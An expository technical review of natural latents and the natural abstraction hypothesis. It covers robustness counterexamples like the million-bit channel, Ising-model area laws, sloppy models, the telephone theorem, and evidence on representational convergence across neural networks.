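A stricter version of the claim is false. It would require the deterministic latent to leave no more dependence unexplained than the stochastic one, and would limit only the growth of the redundancy error. In the comments, the AI model Claude Opus 5 gave a counterexample using the bit that is flipped 10 percent of the time. The stochastic latent is a copy of Alice's bit 1 percent of the time and a blank otherwise. It explains 1 percent of the dependence, with a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant explains none of the dependence, so it doesn't qualify, and any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits,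 a hundred times as much. Making the copies rarer increases the ratio without limit. The proved version avoids this problem because it adds all the errors together, so a constant is allowed and its total error is only slightly larger.

The theorem's constant is currently too large for the bound to be of much use in cases like the bath. With errors of 0.001°C, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 60 bits, but a constant latent has a total error of only 11 bits, and rounding gives 1.25. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error below one bit, we would need a stochastic latent whose errors add up to about a hundredth of a bit.

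## Two agents whose predictions almost agree

The theorem about natural latents tolerates imperfect latents, but it requires both scientists to make exactly the same predictions about the data. No two people or AI systems do. One would hope that a small difference in predictions leads to only a small difference in latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, showed that this is false for a standard measure of difference, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

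D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ].

If the data come from P, D(P‖Q) is the average number of bits of evidence that one draw gives for P over Q. It is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it can differ from D(Q‖P).

### The million-bit channel

Suppose a communication channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ if the channel works, and random and independent of X₁ if it is broken.

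Two engineers disagree about whether the channel works. Priya assigns a probability of 2^(−50), about one in 10^15, to its being broken, and Quentin assigns the same probability to its working. We call their distributions over the data P and Q.

Under P, X₁ and X₂ nearly always match. Quentin's probability for any particular matching pair is 2^(−50) times Priya's, because he expects a match only if the channel works. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of Priya's probability to Quentin's is therefore 50, and D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. Under Q, the strings nearly always differ, and Priya's probability for each differing pair is 2^(−50) times Quentin's, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

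Priya can use X₁ as her latent. It mediates exactly, as either variable always does. X₂ also determines X₁ unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits are missing. Her redundancy error is therefore about 2^(−50) times a million, or 2^(−30) bits, roughly a billionth of a bit.

Quentin can use a blank latent, one that always has the same value. Anyone can compute it, so it has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ under Q, which is again about 2^(−30) bits.

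Both engineers have nearly perfect natural latents, but Priya's carries a million bits about the data and Quentin's carries none. If they swapped latents, each would have an error of about a million bits.

The gap can be much larger. With an N-bit channel and a probability of 2^(−n) for the less likely state, the divergence is about n bits, the errors are about N·2^(−n), and the latents differ by N bits. If n is 100 and N is 2^50, the divergence is about 100 bits and the errors are about 2^(−50), but the latents differ by about 10^15 bits. So no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

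### Is 50 bits a small difference?

Fifty bits is a lot of evidence, even though it is small compared with a million. Someone who saw a single draw could tell whether it came from P or Q with almost no chance of error. Total variation, the measure used earlier for approximate sufficiency, is therefore close to its maximum for these two distributions.

For this channel, the divergence can't be much smaller. For both latents to have errors below one bit, each engineer must give the other's view a probability of less than about one in a million, so the divergence is at least about 20 bits.

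But even a slight disagreement can spoil a latent. Suppose a third engineer thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the channel is broken. This engineer's predictions diverge from Priya's by less than 0.04 bits in either direction. Yet for the third engineer, X₁ has a redundancy error of about 1,000 bits. That is only 0.1 percent of the information X₁ carries, but it is about a trillion times Priya's error. Errors measured in bits are sensitive to rare events that involve a lot of data.

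*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses changing the measure for this reason. But Wentworth and Lorell were reluctant to give up the Kullback-Leibler divergence because they hoped to connect natural latents to thermodynamics, which would need bounds in terms of information.

One alternative is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from P and from Q to an equal mixture of the two. It is at most one bit, and for Priya and Quentin it is almost exactly one bit, so it correctly marks them as far apart. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) used it to repair a different result, about how redrawing a latent affects its errors, after an earlier proof with the Kullback-Leibler divergence turned out to be wrong. The repair makes this measure look promising, but it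 doesn't show that agents who are close by it have similar latents.

### Latents made by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell also looked for a latent that would change less when beliefs change. To construct their candidate, they redraw the variables as in the argument for the maximum-entropy conjecture, but redraw each one only once, given the original values of all the others. The latent is the list of redrawn values, which again contains only shared information. They describe it as competitive with the best natural latent available for the same distribution.

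For the channel, the latent is a pair of strings, one redrawn from X₂ and the other from X₁. Priya's strings are nearly always copies of the data, and Quentin's are nearly always fresh noise. Priya's latent therefore still carries about a million more bits of information about the data than Quentin's.

The engineers agree much more closely about what a given value of the latent would mean. If the two strings match, both conclude that X₁ and X₂ are equal to that string. Even Quentin finds this far more likely than a million-bit match by chance. If the strings differ, Quentin takes them for noise and thinks X₁ and X₂ could be anything. Priya assigns this explanation a probability of only about 2^(−100), so their predictions about the data differ by about 100 bits. That is twice the original divergence, but it doesn't grow with the size of the channel.

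A July 2024 addition to the post gives a general bound on how much two agents can disagree, on average, about the data given the resampled latent. The bound grows with the number of variables, n. By the chain rule, if the agents' disagreement about the data is D, each of the n redraws adds at most another D, so their disagreement about the data and latent together is at most (n+1)·D. Their disagreement about the data given the latent can't be larger than that.

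For the channel, the bound is 150 bits, while the actual figure is about 100. For 1,000 variables, the bound is 1,001 times D, which is often useless. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre and expect that a better one exists. For now, they suggest applying the method to only a few variables at a time.

### Latents that work for every mixture

Another approach is to accept a latent only if it stays natural when the agent's beliefs shift. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a post from August 2024, begins with the question of what makes a marker's redness the same thing as a car's. It considers a mixture of several distributions over the same variables, such as photographs that might show a marker or a car. If a latent stays natural for the mixture as the weights change, it is also approximately natural for each distribution separately.

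The post proves this for two meanings of "remains so". In the first, the errors stay below some limit for every choice of weights. This includes putting all the weight on one distribution, so the conclusion follows immediately. In the second, the errors are small at the current weights and don't change to first order when the weights change slightly. If the error for the mixture is ε, the error for a distribution with weight α is then at most ε/α.

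This guarantee is weak when α is tiny. Priya's beliefs are a mixture in which the broken channel has weight 2^(−50). Dividing her error of about 2^(−30) by this weight gives a limit of a million bits, and her latent's error does reach that limit when the channel is broken. Her latent isn't robust in either sense, since moving 0.1 percent of the weight to the broken channel adds about 1,000 bits of error.

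The channel does have a robust latent. Let Λ be the common string if X₁ and X₂ match, and blank if they differ. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are almost independent. Either string determines Λ except for whether the two strings match, which is at most one bit of information. The errors of Λ are therefore at most one bit for any mixture of the two distributions.

| Latent | Largest error for Priya (bits) | For the third engineer | For Quentin |
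|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2^(−30) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blank | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2^(−30) |
| Common string or blank | 2^(−44) | 0.01 | 2^(−44) |

All three engineers could use this latent. Priya would expect it to contain a million bits and Quentin would expect a blank, but they would agree about what each value means. So the counterexample shows that the natural latent conditions allow them to choose very different concepts, even though they could share this one.

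A reader of the original post suggested that when people have two incompatible theories of a system, they usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which theory is right, rather than blending the concepts into one set. The robust latent for the channel roughly fits this description, because its value also shows whether the channel works. This is possible only because the two strings together make it obvious whether the channel works, and other systems may not have such a latent.

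### A common reference

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also raises the possibility of defining natural latents by the true distribution of the environment. Each agent would then look for latents that, as far as it can tell, are natural for that distribution. The original theorem would apply, because there would be only one distribution. If the channel does work, Quentin's blank latent is a mistake. The post doesn't develop this idea or specify how well agents would have to know the true distribution.

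*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. Two agents see the same strings of data and look for the shortest description of them. A natural latent is now a string Λ that meets two conditions:

- Λ, together with a separate piece of extra information for each data string, gives a nearly shortest description of all the data.
- For each data string, Λ and some extra information give a nearly shortest description of that string alone.

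The post proves that if two agents each find such a latent, a short program can convert either latent into the other. The program's length depends on how much longer the descriptions are than the shortest possible ones, and on a term that grows only logarithmically.

For the channel, the latent depends on the actual strings. If two random-looking strings match, the latent is essentially the string they share, and otherwise it is essentially blank. Priya's and Quentin's different expectations no longer matter much, because building an expectation worth 50 bits into an agent's programming language would change the lengths of descriptions by only about 50 bits. This version therefore avoids the tiny-mixtures problem, but it requires the agents to see the same data, and no program can find the shortest description in general.

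### Should small updates change concepts?

Some readers doubted that the counterexample was a problem. One imagined two competing theories of brain activity and a short paper that reports a decisive experiment. Researchers who read it would rightly change how they divide up the brain, even though the paper contains far less information than the brain. They might learn the result by repeating the experiment, studying the paper or skimming its abstract, so the number of bits they receive has little to do with how much their concepts should change.

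The channel example supports this objection. Quentin needs to compare only the first 60 bits of the input and output. If they all match, his odds that the channel works rise from one in 2^50 to about 1,000 to 1. Priya needs just one mismatch to be certain that it is broken. Both would be right to change their latents.

Another reader compared such cases to phase changes, where one should expect sudden jumps, but hoped the cases would be rare. Nobody in the discussion estimated how often they occur.

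The reader with the brain example also suggested a different measure of distance. If abstractions are useful because they help an agent control the world, two distributions should count as close when an agent using either one would take similar actions. The measure would then have to cover the effects of the agent's interventions as well as its passive observations. The reader did not offer a definition or a theorem.

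### Do trained models disagree in this way?

One participant argued that the two agents in the counterexample live in "very epistemically different worlds", and that AI systems trained on similar data probably don't. That claim is plausible for anything the data cover well, since a little shared evidence would settle a disagreement like Priya and Quentin's. The argument is less reassuring for rare events, because the training data may contain almost no evidence about them.

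Work on neural networks gives some reason for caution. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that assign a vector f(x) to each input and a vector g(y) to each possible label, such as the next word or the content of a picture. The probability of label y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models make identical predictions and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear transformation converts one model's vectors into the other's.

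They proved that this fails when the predictions are only close. In their construction, two models give the highest probability to the same label for every input but arrange the label vectors differently. Lengthening these vectors pushes the probability of that label towards 1 in both models. The divergence between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but the input vectors don't move, and no linear transformation makes them match. The remaining difference in predictions is over labels to which both models give almost no probability. Unlike the channel, this example works at any divergence above zero.

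They also found substantially different representations in networks that did about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The cause seemed similar to the one in the proof.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proved that a small distance between the models' *logits* does guarantee similar representations. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model turns into probabilities, and comparing them directly counts disagreements about unlikely labels in full. A small Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if every label always has at least some minimum probability τ. Even then, the squared logit distance can be up to 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

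These results are about whether a linear transformation relates two sets of vectors. The vectors needn't satisfy mediation or redundancy, so the results are only indirect evidence about natural latents. But they show that models trained on the same data can have different representations, even when the models perform about equally well.

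## Gases, magnets and other physical matter

Physics offers the strongest case that compact summaries are common. An engineer can predict how a cubic metre of air will respond to heating or squeezing from its temperature, pressure and volume, without knowing the position of any of its roughly 10^25 molecules. For simple models of matter, physicists can also calculate how much information a summary keeps, which is rarely possible for text or photographs. The size of the summary depends heavily on what we want to know.

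### The temperature of a magnet

The *Ising model* is a standard simplified magnet. Suppose it is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 atoms, each with a *spin* that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to line up, an outside magnetic field pulls all of them in one direction, and heat flips them at random. In thermal equilibrium, an arrangement s of the spins has probability

P(s) = (1/Z) · exp( β·Σ s_i·s_j + h·Σ s_i ).

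The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all spins. In suitable units, β is 1 divided by the temperature, and h is the field divided by the temperature.

This is an exponential family with two features. The sum over neighbours measures the energy stored in their alignment, and the sum of the spins is the magnetization. Together they contain all the information in a snapshot of the million spins about the temperature and the field. Each sum has about a million possible values, so the two together fit in 40 bits. By a rough calculation, a single snapshot of a hot magnet determines β to within about 0.0007.

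The velocities of the molecules in a gas are independent draws from a normal distribution whose variance is proportional to the temperature, so their total kinetic energy is a sufficient statistic for the temperature.

The exponential form was an assumption about the data in earlier examples, but here it has a physical cause, which Shalizi explains in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). When a small system exchanges energy with much larger surroundings, the probability of each of its states is proportional to the number of ways the surroundings can be arranged with the remaining energy. That number falls almost exactly exponentially as the system takes more energy.

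*The Role of Sufficiency and of Estimation in Thermodynamics* (Mandelbrot, 1962) points out that physicists found much of this before statisticians. Under certain regularity conditions, the physicist Leo Szilard had shown, only Gibbs's distribution for thermal equilibrium has a single number as a sufficient statistic. Mandelbrot therefore credited Szilard with anticipating the PKD theorem and with inventing sufficiency alongside Fisher. In general, quantities that add up over the parts of a body, such as energy, are sufficient for matching quantities that are the same throughout it, such as temperature. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (Balsubramani, 2025) derives counterparts of the laws of thermodynamics for exponential families.

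Mandelbrot also used statistics to clarify what temperature means for an isolated body. Such a body has a fixed energy, so Gibbs's distribution doesn't strictly apply to it. He proposed imagining that the body was once in contact with surroundings at some temperature, and treating its own temperature as an estimate of theirs. Boltzmann's usual definition then gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. For ten atoms of a simple gas with total energy E, this estimate of β is 15/E, while the unbiased estimate is 14/E. For 10^23 atoms, the difference is far too small to measure.

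Two observers who each see half of the magnet will also nearly agree on β. By the same rough calculation, their estimates typically differ by about 0.0014.

### Predicting one half from the other

If we know the temperature and the field and want to predict the right half of the magnet from the left half, the energy and magnetization of the left half are no longer sufficient. Spins interact only with their neighbours, so the left half affects the right half only through the column of 1,000 spins next to the cut. Once we know this column, the other 499,000 spins on the left do not improve the prediction.

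The column is therefore an exact summary, and no smaller one exists. Each of its spins acts on the spin across the cut, so any two different columns give different predictions. For this task, the exact summary takes 1,000 bits instead of 40, and its size grows with the width of the magnet.

Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues (2007), in *Area laws in quantum systems*, derived a general limit of this kind, known as an *area law*. It covers any classical body in equilibrium whose interactions have a finite range. If A and B are two parts of the body and each site has d possible states, then

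I(A;B) = I(∂A;∂B) ≤ |∂A| · log₂ d.

Here ∂A and ∂B are the sites in each part that interact directly with sites outside it, and |∂A| is the number of such sites in A. The shared information can grow with the area of the boundary but not with the volume behind it. This greatly limits how much information the parts can share, but the amount can still be large. If we cut a cube of 10^24 atoms in half, about 10^16 atoms lie along each side of the cut.

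The halves usually share much less information than the limit allows. Lau and Grassberger (2012), in *Information theoretic aspects of the two-dimensional Ising model*, calculated how much they share in magnets shaped like long cylinders. Białas, Korcyl and Stebel (2023), in *Mutual information of spin systems from autoregressive neural networks*, estimated it for several other shapes. For a cylinder 1,000 spins around, with no outside field, their results imply roughly the following amounts, where the critical temperature is the one below which most spins line up even without a field.

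| Temperature as a multiple of the critical temperature | Information shared by the two halves |
|---|---|
| 4.4 | 7 bits |
| 1.06 | 134 bits (the maximum) |
| 1 | 102 bits |
| Close to 0 | 1 bit |

In *Mutual information in classical spin models*, Wilms, Troyer and Verstraete (2010) explain the last row. Nearly all the spins in a very cold magnet point the same way, so you can learn from one half only whether the other half points up or down. The shared information peaks above the critical temperature, which surprised them because correlations extend furthest at the critical temperature. They suggest that the shared information depends on how many separate clusters of linked spins the cut between the halves passes through, since clusters are tiny in a hot magnet and a cold magnet has one huge cluster.

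Most of the shared information is about details near the cut, so leaving a gap between the regions removes it. At 10 percent above the critical temperature, correlations fade over a distance of about six spins. By a rough calculation, two regions separated by an ignored strip 100 spins wide share far less than a billionth of a bit. In a cold magnet, the regions still share one bit across the gap, which is the magnet's overall direction. That direction is almost a perfect natural latent for the two regions, because we can work it out from either one and they are nearly independent once we know it.

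At the critical temperature, correlations between a magnet's spins don't become negligible at any distance. Lau and Grassberger found that, in a very large critical magnet, the information shared by the two halves of a row of n spins grows like log n. This puts the magnet in the logarithmic grade of compactness, along with a coin of unknown bias.

Quantum matter in equilibrium also follows an area law. According to *Quantum many-body systems in thermal equilibrium* (2022), a very general version holds in any number of dimensions and at all temperatures. Wolf and colleagues derived a limit proportional to β, the inverse temperature, and *Exact High-Temperature Quantum Area Law* (2026) improves this to β² at high temperatures. The guarantee applies only in equilibrium, and *Area law violation for the mutual information in a nonequilibrium steady state* (2013) describes a steady state outside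 equilibrium in which the shared information grows faster than the boundary.

### Conservation, noise and chaos

We usually want to predict coarse properties of the matter on the other side of a boundary, rather than every spin or molecule. A few numbers are often enough for this, partly because some quantities are conserved while most details become useless for prediction.

Suppose someone releases gas into one corner of a sealed, insulated box. The gas soon spreads out, and its pressure then depends only on the volume of the box, the number of molecules and their total energy. The walls keep all three fixed. Knowing where the molecules started no longer helps with any practical forecast.

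Chaos quickly makes those details useless. By a rough calculation, each collision in ordinary air multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by about 200. Ten collisions take a nanosecond or two and multiply the error by about 10^23. Noise has a similar effect, because influences that an observer isn't tracking disturb a signal at every step. *Natural Abstractions* lists chaos, noise and the local nature of physical interactions as the reasons most information about a system doesn't appear in many places. A mouse running from a cat can ignore the movement of each hair on the cat, because noise soon drowns out any effect the hairs have.

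The exact state of a perfectly isolated classical gas at any moment determines its state at every earlier moment, so chaos doesn't destroy information in the gas. Observers lose the details only if they have limited precision or see only part of the system.

### Relevant directions and sloppy models

Physicists use the *renormalization group* to explain why microscopic details matter so little. They describe a system at a coarser scale, work out the parameters of that description, and repeat. Near a critical point, each step enlarges some combinations of parameters, called *relevant*, and shrinks the others.

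The two-dimensional Ising magnet has two relevant combinations of parameters, the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature. Each time the scale doubles, the field grows by a factor of about 3.7 and the temperature distance by a factor of 2. After ten doublings, they are about 440,000 and 1,000 times as large, while a combination that shrinks to a quarter at each step has fallen to a millionth of its original size. Boiling liquids near their critical points have entirely different components from magnets, but the same two kinds of parameter describe their large-scale behaviour.

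*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect with Fisher information. Each eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue shows how precisely data can determine that combination.

Their first model describes particles that start at one site on a line. At each step, a particle can stay where it is or hop up to three sites in either direction, and seven parameters set the rates of these moves. After one step, the particles' positions reveal all seven parameters equally well. After many steps, three combinations stand out:

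- the rate at which the number of particles grows or shrinks
- their average drift
- how fast they spread out

These are the three terms of the standard diffusion equation. Further combinations describe finer features of the particles' distribution, such as its skew. Each becomes smaller relative to the one before it, by a factor proportional to the number of steps. This is why we can predict how small particles spread through water without knowing the shape of a water molecule, and why we can't work out that shape from how they spread.

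Machta and colleagues' other model was an Ising magnet of 64 by 64 spins at its critical temperature. Its 13 parameters were the field and the strengths of various interactions between nearby spins. With every spin visible, two combinations of parameters were especially easy to measure, while the rest were all about equally hard. They then hid half the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remaining ones, and so on. The eigenvalues for the temperature and the field barely changed, while the others shrank at every step.

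When all the spins are visible, the 13 sums that go with the parameters are an exact summary. When some spins are hidden, these sums are generally no longer an exact summary, because the hidden spins create indirect interactions among larger and larger groups of visible ones. Coarsening can therefore make the exact summary more complicated, even as it makes an approximate summary with two parameters more accurate.

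Machta and colleagues compared these results with models from other sciences, including a model of chemical signalling in cells and a neural network. These models are *sloppy*, meaning that their predictions depend mainly on a few combinations of parameters. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, often over a factor of more than 10 billion. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the same pattern explains why people can understand a complex world at all.

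This is good evidence that many systems have simple approximate laws. But whether a sloppy spectrum appears depends on what one observes. Neither the particles nor the magnet had one at the finest scale, and measuring parameters one at a time will not reveal one either. Scientists may also prefer to study collective behaviour that simple models describe well. The eigenvalues depend on the units of the parameters, so comparisons between fields need care.

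A system can follow simple laws even if its state has no small summary. Two parameters determine the statistics of a critical magnet's large-scale patterns. But any particular critical magnet has patches of up and down spins of every size, and describing where they are takes far more than two numbers. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires small summaries of particular things, such as a gear or a tree, as well as of the laws they follow.

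### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's telephone theorem is an attempt to say in general which information about a particular state survives over long distances. *The Telephone Theorem* compares the world to the children's game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on the later versions, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In physics, these could be successive layers of matter around an object, or the states of a system at successive times.

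The mutual information between M₀ and M_n cannot increase with n or fall below zero, so it converges. By the theorem, there are functions f_n such that f_n(M_n) contains all the information M_n has about M₀, and the values of these functions converge as n grows. In the limit, information about M₀ is therefore either lost or carried by quantities that pass unchanged from one layer to the next.

The proof uses the posterior as a minimal sufficient statistic. Let f_n(M_n) be the probability distribution of M₀ given M_n. Far along the chain, almost no further information about M₀ disappears, so M_n and a later version must give nearly the same distribution for M₀, and this distribution is the quantity that survives.

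For example, suppose each person in a long line passes on a fair bit but gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. After ten people, the bit carries about 0.56 bits of information about the original. After 100 people, it carries only 0.013 bits, and the amount approaches zero as the line gets longer. If nobody ever makes a mistake, the whole bit survives.

Wentworth wrote that, if the proofs held up, it was "basically proven" that most physical systems have low-dimensional summaries at a distance, although the dimension still needed work. Chan, Lang and Jenner disagreed in *Natural Abstractions* because low dimension is central to the claim and the theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. For example, if M_n is the exact state of an isolated classical gas after n seconds, the conserved summary contains as much information as the full state of the gas.

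A reader put this criticism more harshly in a comment titled *Uncharitable Summary*. On this reading, the theorem shows little more than that one can't keep losing information forever, though the reader still found the proof nontrivial.

In response to the review mentioned earlier, Wentworth conceded that calling the claim basically proven was too strong, because exactly conserved quantities need not be low-dimensional.

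Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorem is about an infinite limit, whereas useful concepts apply over finite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out any trace of it in another galaxy or in the distant future. The theorem gives no rate at which information disappears, so it provides no way to separate the gear's speed from any other detail that eventually gets lost.

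A cold magnet is an extreme example. In a long cylinder, the rings of spins form the kind of chain the theorem describes. The magnet's most useful summary is the overall direction of its spins. By a rough calculation, if the cylinder is 1,000 spins around and about 12 percent below its critical temperature, that direction persists for something like 10^100 rings. But an occasional reversal is possible at any temperature above zero, so even this summary is lost in the limit used in the theorem.

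Wentworth agreed that finite distances were the right setting, and later said that extending the theory to them had been harder than expected. An alternative is to define abstractions by redundancy instead of distance. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* counts a gear's rotation as an abstraction because we can infer it from any chunk of the metal, and once we know it, the remaining jitter in distant chunks is independent. Wentworth and Lorell develop this idea into natural latents, which have explicit error bounds and don't need an infinite limit. But redundancy by itself doesn't limit the size of a summary either.

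### Matter that stores a lot of information

A liquid that cools quickly can become a glass, whose molecules are stuck in a disordered arrangement. The arrangement is *metastable*, meaning another arrangement would have lower energy but the molecules can't easily reach it. The number of such arrangements grows exponentially with the number of molecules. Measurements of the entropy that glasses retain at very low temperatures suggest on the order of one bit per molecule. By that estimate, a gram of window glass holds about 10^22 bits of information about how it solidified, much of which can last for centuries.

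The molecular arrangement in a pane of glass persists over time but has no simple description. The arrangement in one half of the pane also gives almost no information about the arrangement in the other half. A definition of abstractions based on what persists over time would therefore include this information, while one based on redundancy between distant regions would exclude nearly all of it.

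*Spin glasses* are magnets in which some pairs of spins tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. They have a great many metastable states. If the interactions have a finite range, the area law still applies in equilibrium, so the size of the boundary between two halves limits how much information they share. Finding the typical states is much harder than for an ordinary magnet. Białas and colleagues say their neural network method could in principle handle spin glasses, but that training is difficult because a network may miss whole groups of likely states.

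Engineers use metastable matter to store data. A 20-terabyte hard disk holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits in tiny magnetic regions, each of which keeps its direction for years. Predicting what the disk will contain tomorrow requires knowing nearly all of those bits today. A complete backup puts the same information in a second place, which makes it redundant across space as well as time.

Apart from rare mutations, a cell from a person's left hand and one from the right hand contain the same genome. The genome can be determined from either cell, and it explains nearly all the similarity between their DNA sequences, so it is close to a perfect natural latent for the two sequences. However, it has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, which comes to about 6 billion bits without compression. In most matter at equilibrium, distant regions are nearly independent, but these cells share all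 this information because both inherited copies of it from the same fertilized egg.

Printed books are similar. At about one bit per character, a novel of 600,000 characters contains roughly 600,000 bits. Every copy has the same text, so two readers in different cities can each recover all of it, but a few numbers can't replace it.

These summaries are still small compared with the objects that contain them. A human body has about 10^28 atoms, so even 6 billion bits is a tiny fraction of a full description. The examples therefore fit the claim that most physical systems have summaries much smaller than themselves, but they count against the stronger claim that widely shared information must fit in a few numbers or in a human mind.

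Wentworth makes a similar point with tree DNA. If only one tree were left, most of its genetic sequence would predict nothing far from the tree. When there are many related trees, the part of the sequence they share becomes a natural abstraction. It is too large for anyone to hold in mind, but people can still refer to it and reason about it. For example, a botanist who has never seen an oak's genome knows that a leaf from any of its branches would be enough to sequence it.

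## Neural networks trained separately

If compact natural latents are common, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that neural networks that separately learn good models of the same world should contain many of the same latents. Researchers can test this more easily on networks than on people, because they can record everything a network computes.

### How to measure agreement

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation*. We can't compare two networks' lists directly, because one may have 768 numbers and the other 4,096, and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Researchers usually compare which inputs have similar representations in each network. If one network processes photographs and the other processes text, they use photographs with captions and check whether photographs with similar representations in the first network have captions with similar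 representations in the second.

The *nearest-neighbour score* uses a set of n such items. For each item, we make one list per network of the k other items that the network places closest to it. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists. Two unrelated networks score k/(n−1).

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, also takes account of how similar the items are. Let K and L be the two networks' tables of similarities between items, centred so that every row and column averages zero. Then

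CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

which is 1 if the tables are proportional. Other tests match individual features across networks or learn to translate one network's representations into another's.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring how often the ten nearest neighbours of a caption in a language model matched those of its image in a vision model. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. The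 score reached about 0.16, compared with 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests three reasons why separately trained networks may learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

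They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealized world of discrete events, in which each kind of sensor records events through its own one-to-one code. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under suitable conditions, the similarity such a network assigns to observations a and b approaches

log [ P(a,b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ]

plus a constant. A one-to-one code doesn't change these probabilities, so networks with different sensors end up with the same similarities.

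Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph. Another problem is that a representation has at most a few thousand numbers, so it can reproduce a table of similarities between billions of items only if the table has a very simple structure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), who raise this problem in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, know of no evidence that it does. The argument therefore assumes a kind of compactness instead of explaining it.

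### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 1,024 random points in 4,096 dimensions have a CKA of about 0.8. Real representations vary mainly in fewer directions, so their scores are inflated less, but the inflation still grows with the network's width. Deeper networks are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

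In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects. They shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times, recalculated the best match each time, and rescaled the scores so that only scores above what shuffling usually produces count as agreement. They then repeated the 2024 comparison with 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

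*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two networks' *minimum spanning trees* share. A network's minimum spanning tree is the set of n−1 links that connects all n items with the least total length. All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

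This measure depends heavily on local structure, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. The correlation of 0.968 between the tree and nearest-neighbour scores is therefore unsurprising.

You et al. also compared distances, giving each shared link less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length. When a 10 percent mismatch cut a link's credit to 37 percent, the tree score fell to 35 percent of its original value and the nearest-neighbour score to 39 percent. When a 1 percent mismatch had the same effect, both scores fell below 6 percent of their original values. Larger models' tendency to agree more also weakened as the penalty got stricter. By a rough calculation, these figures are what we would expect if the lengths differed by 15 to 20 percent on average. This may not be close agreement,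 because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

### Coarse agreement

In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent, and the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when better matches are available, by increasing the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million. The ten-neighbour score between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car. Two networks of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed much closer under the same test.

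A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for 15 million candidates. But almost all of the closest neighbours differ, whereas identical representations would share them all in a collection of any size. The score stayed stable when the list of neighbours grew with the collection to always cover the closest 1 percent, which is a coarser kind of agreement. Gröger and You and their colleagues used the original 1,024 items in their main comparisons, so their results are mostly about this coarser agreement.

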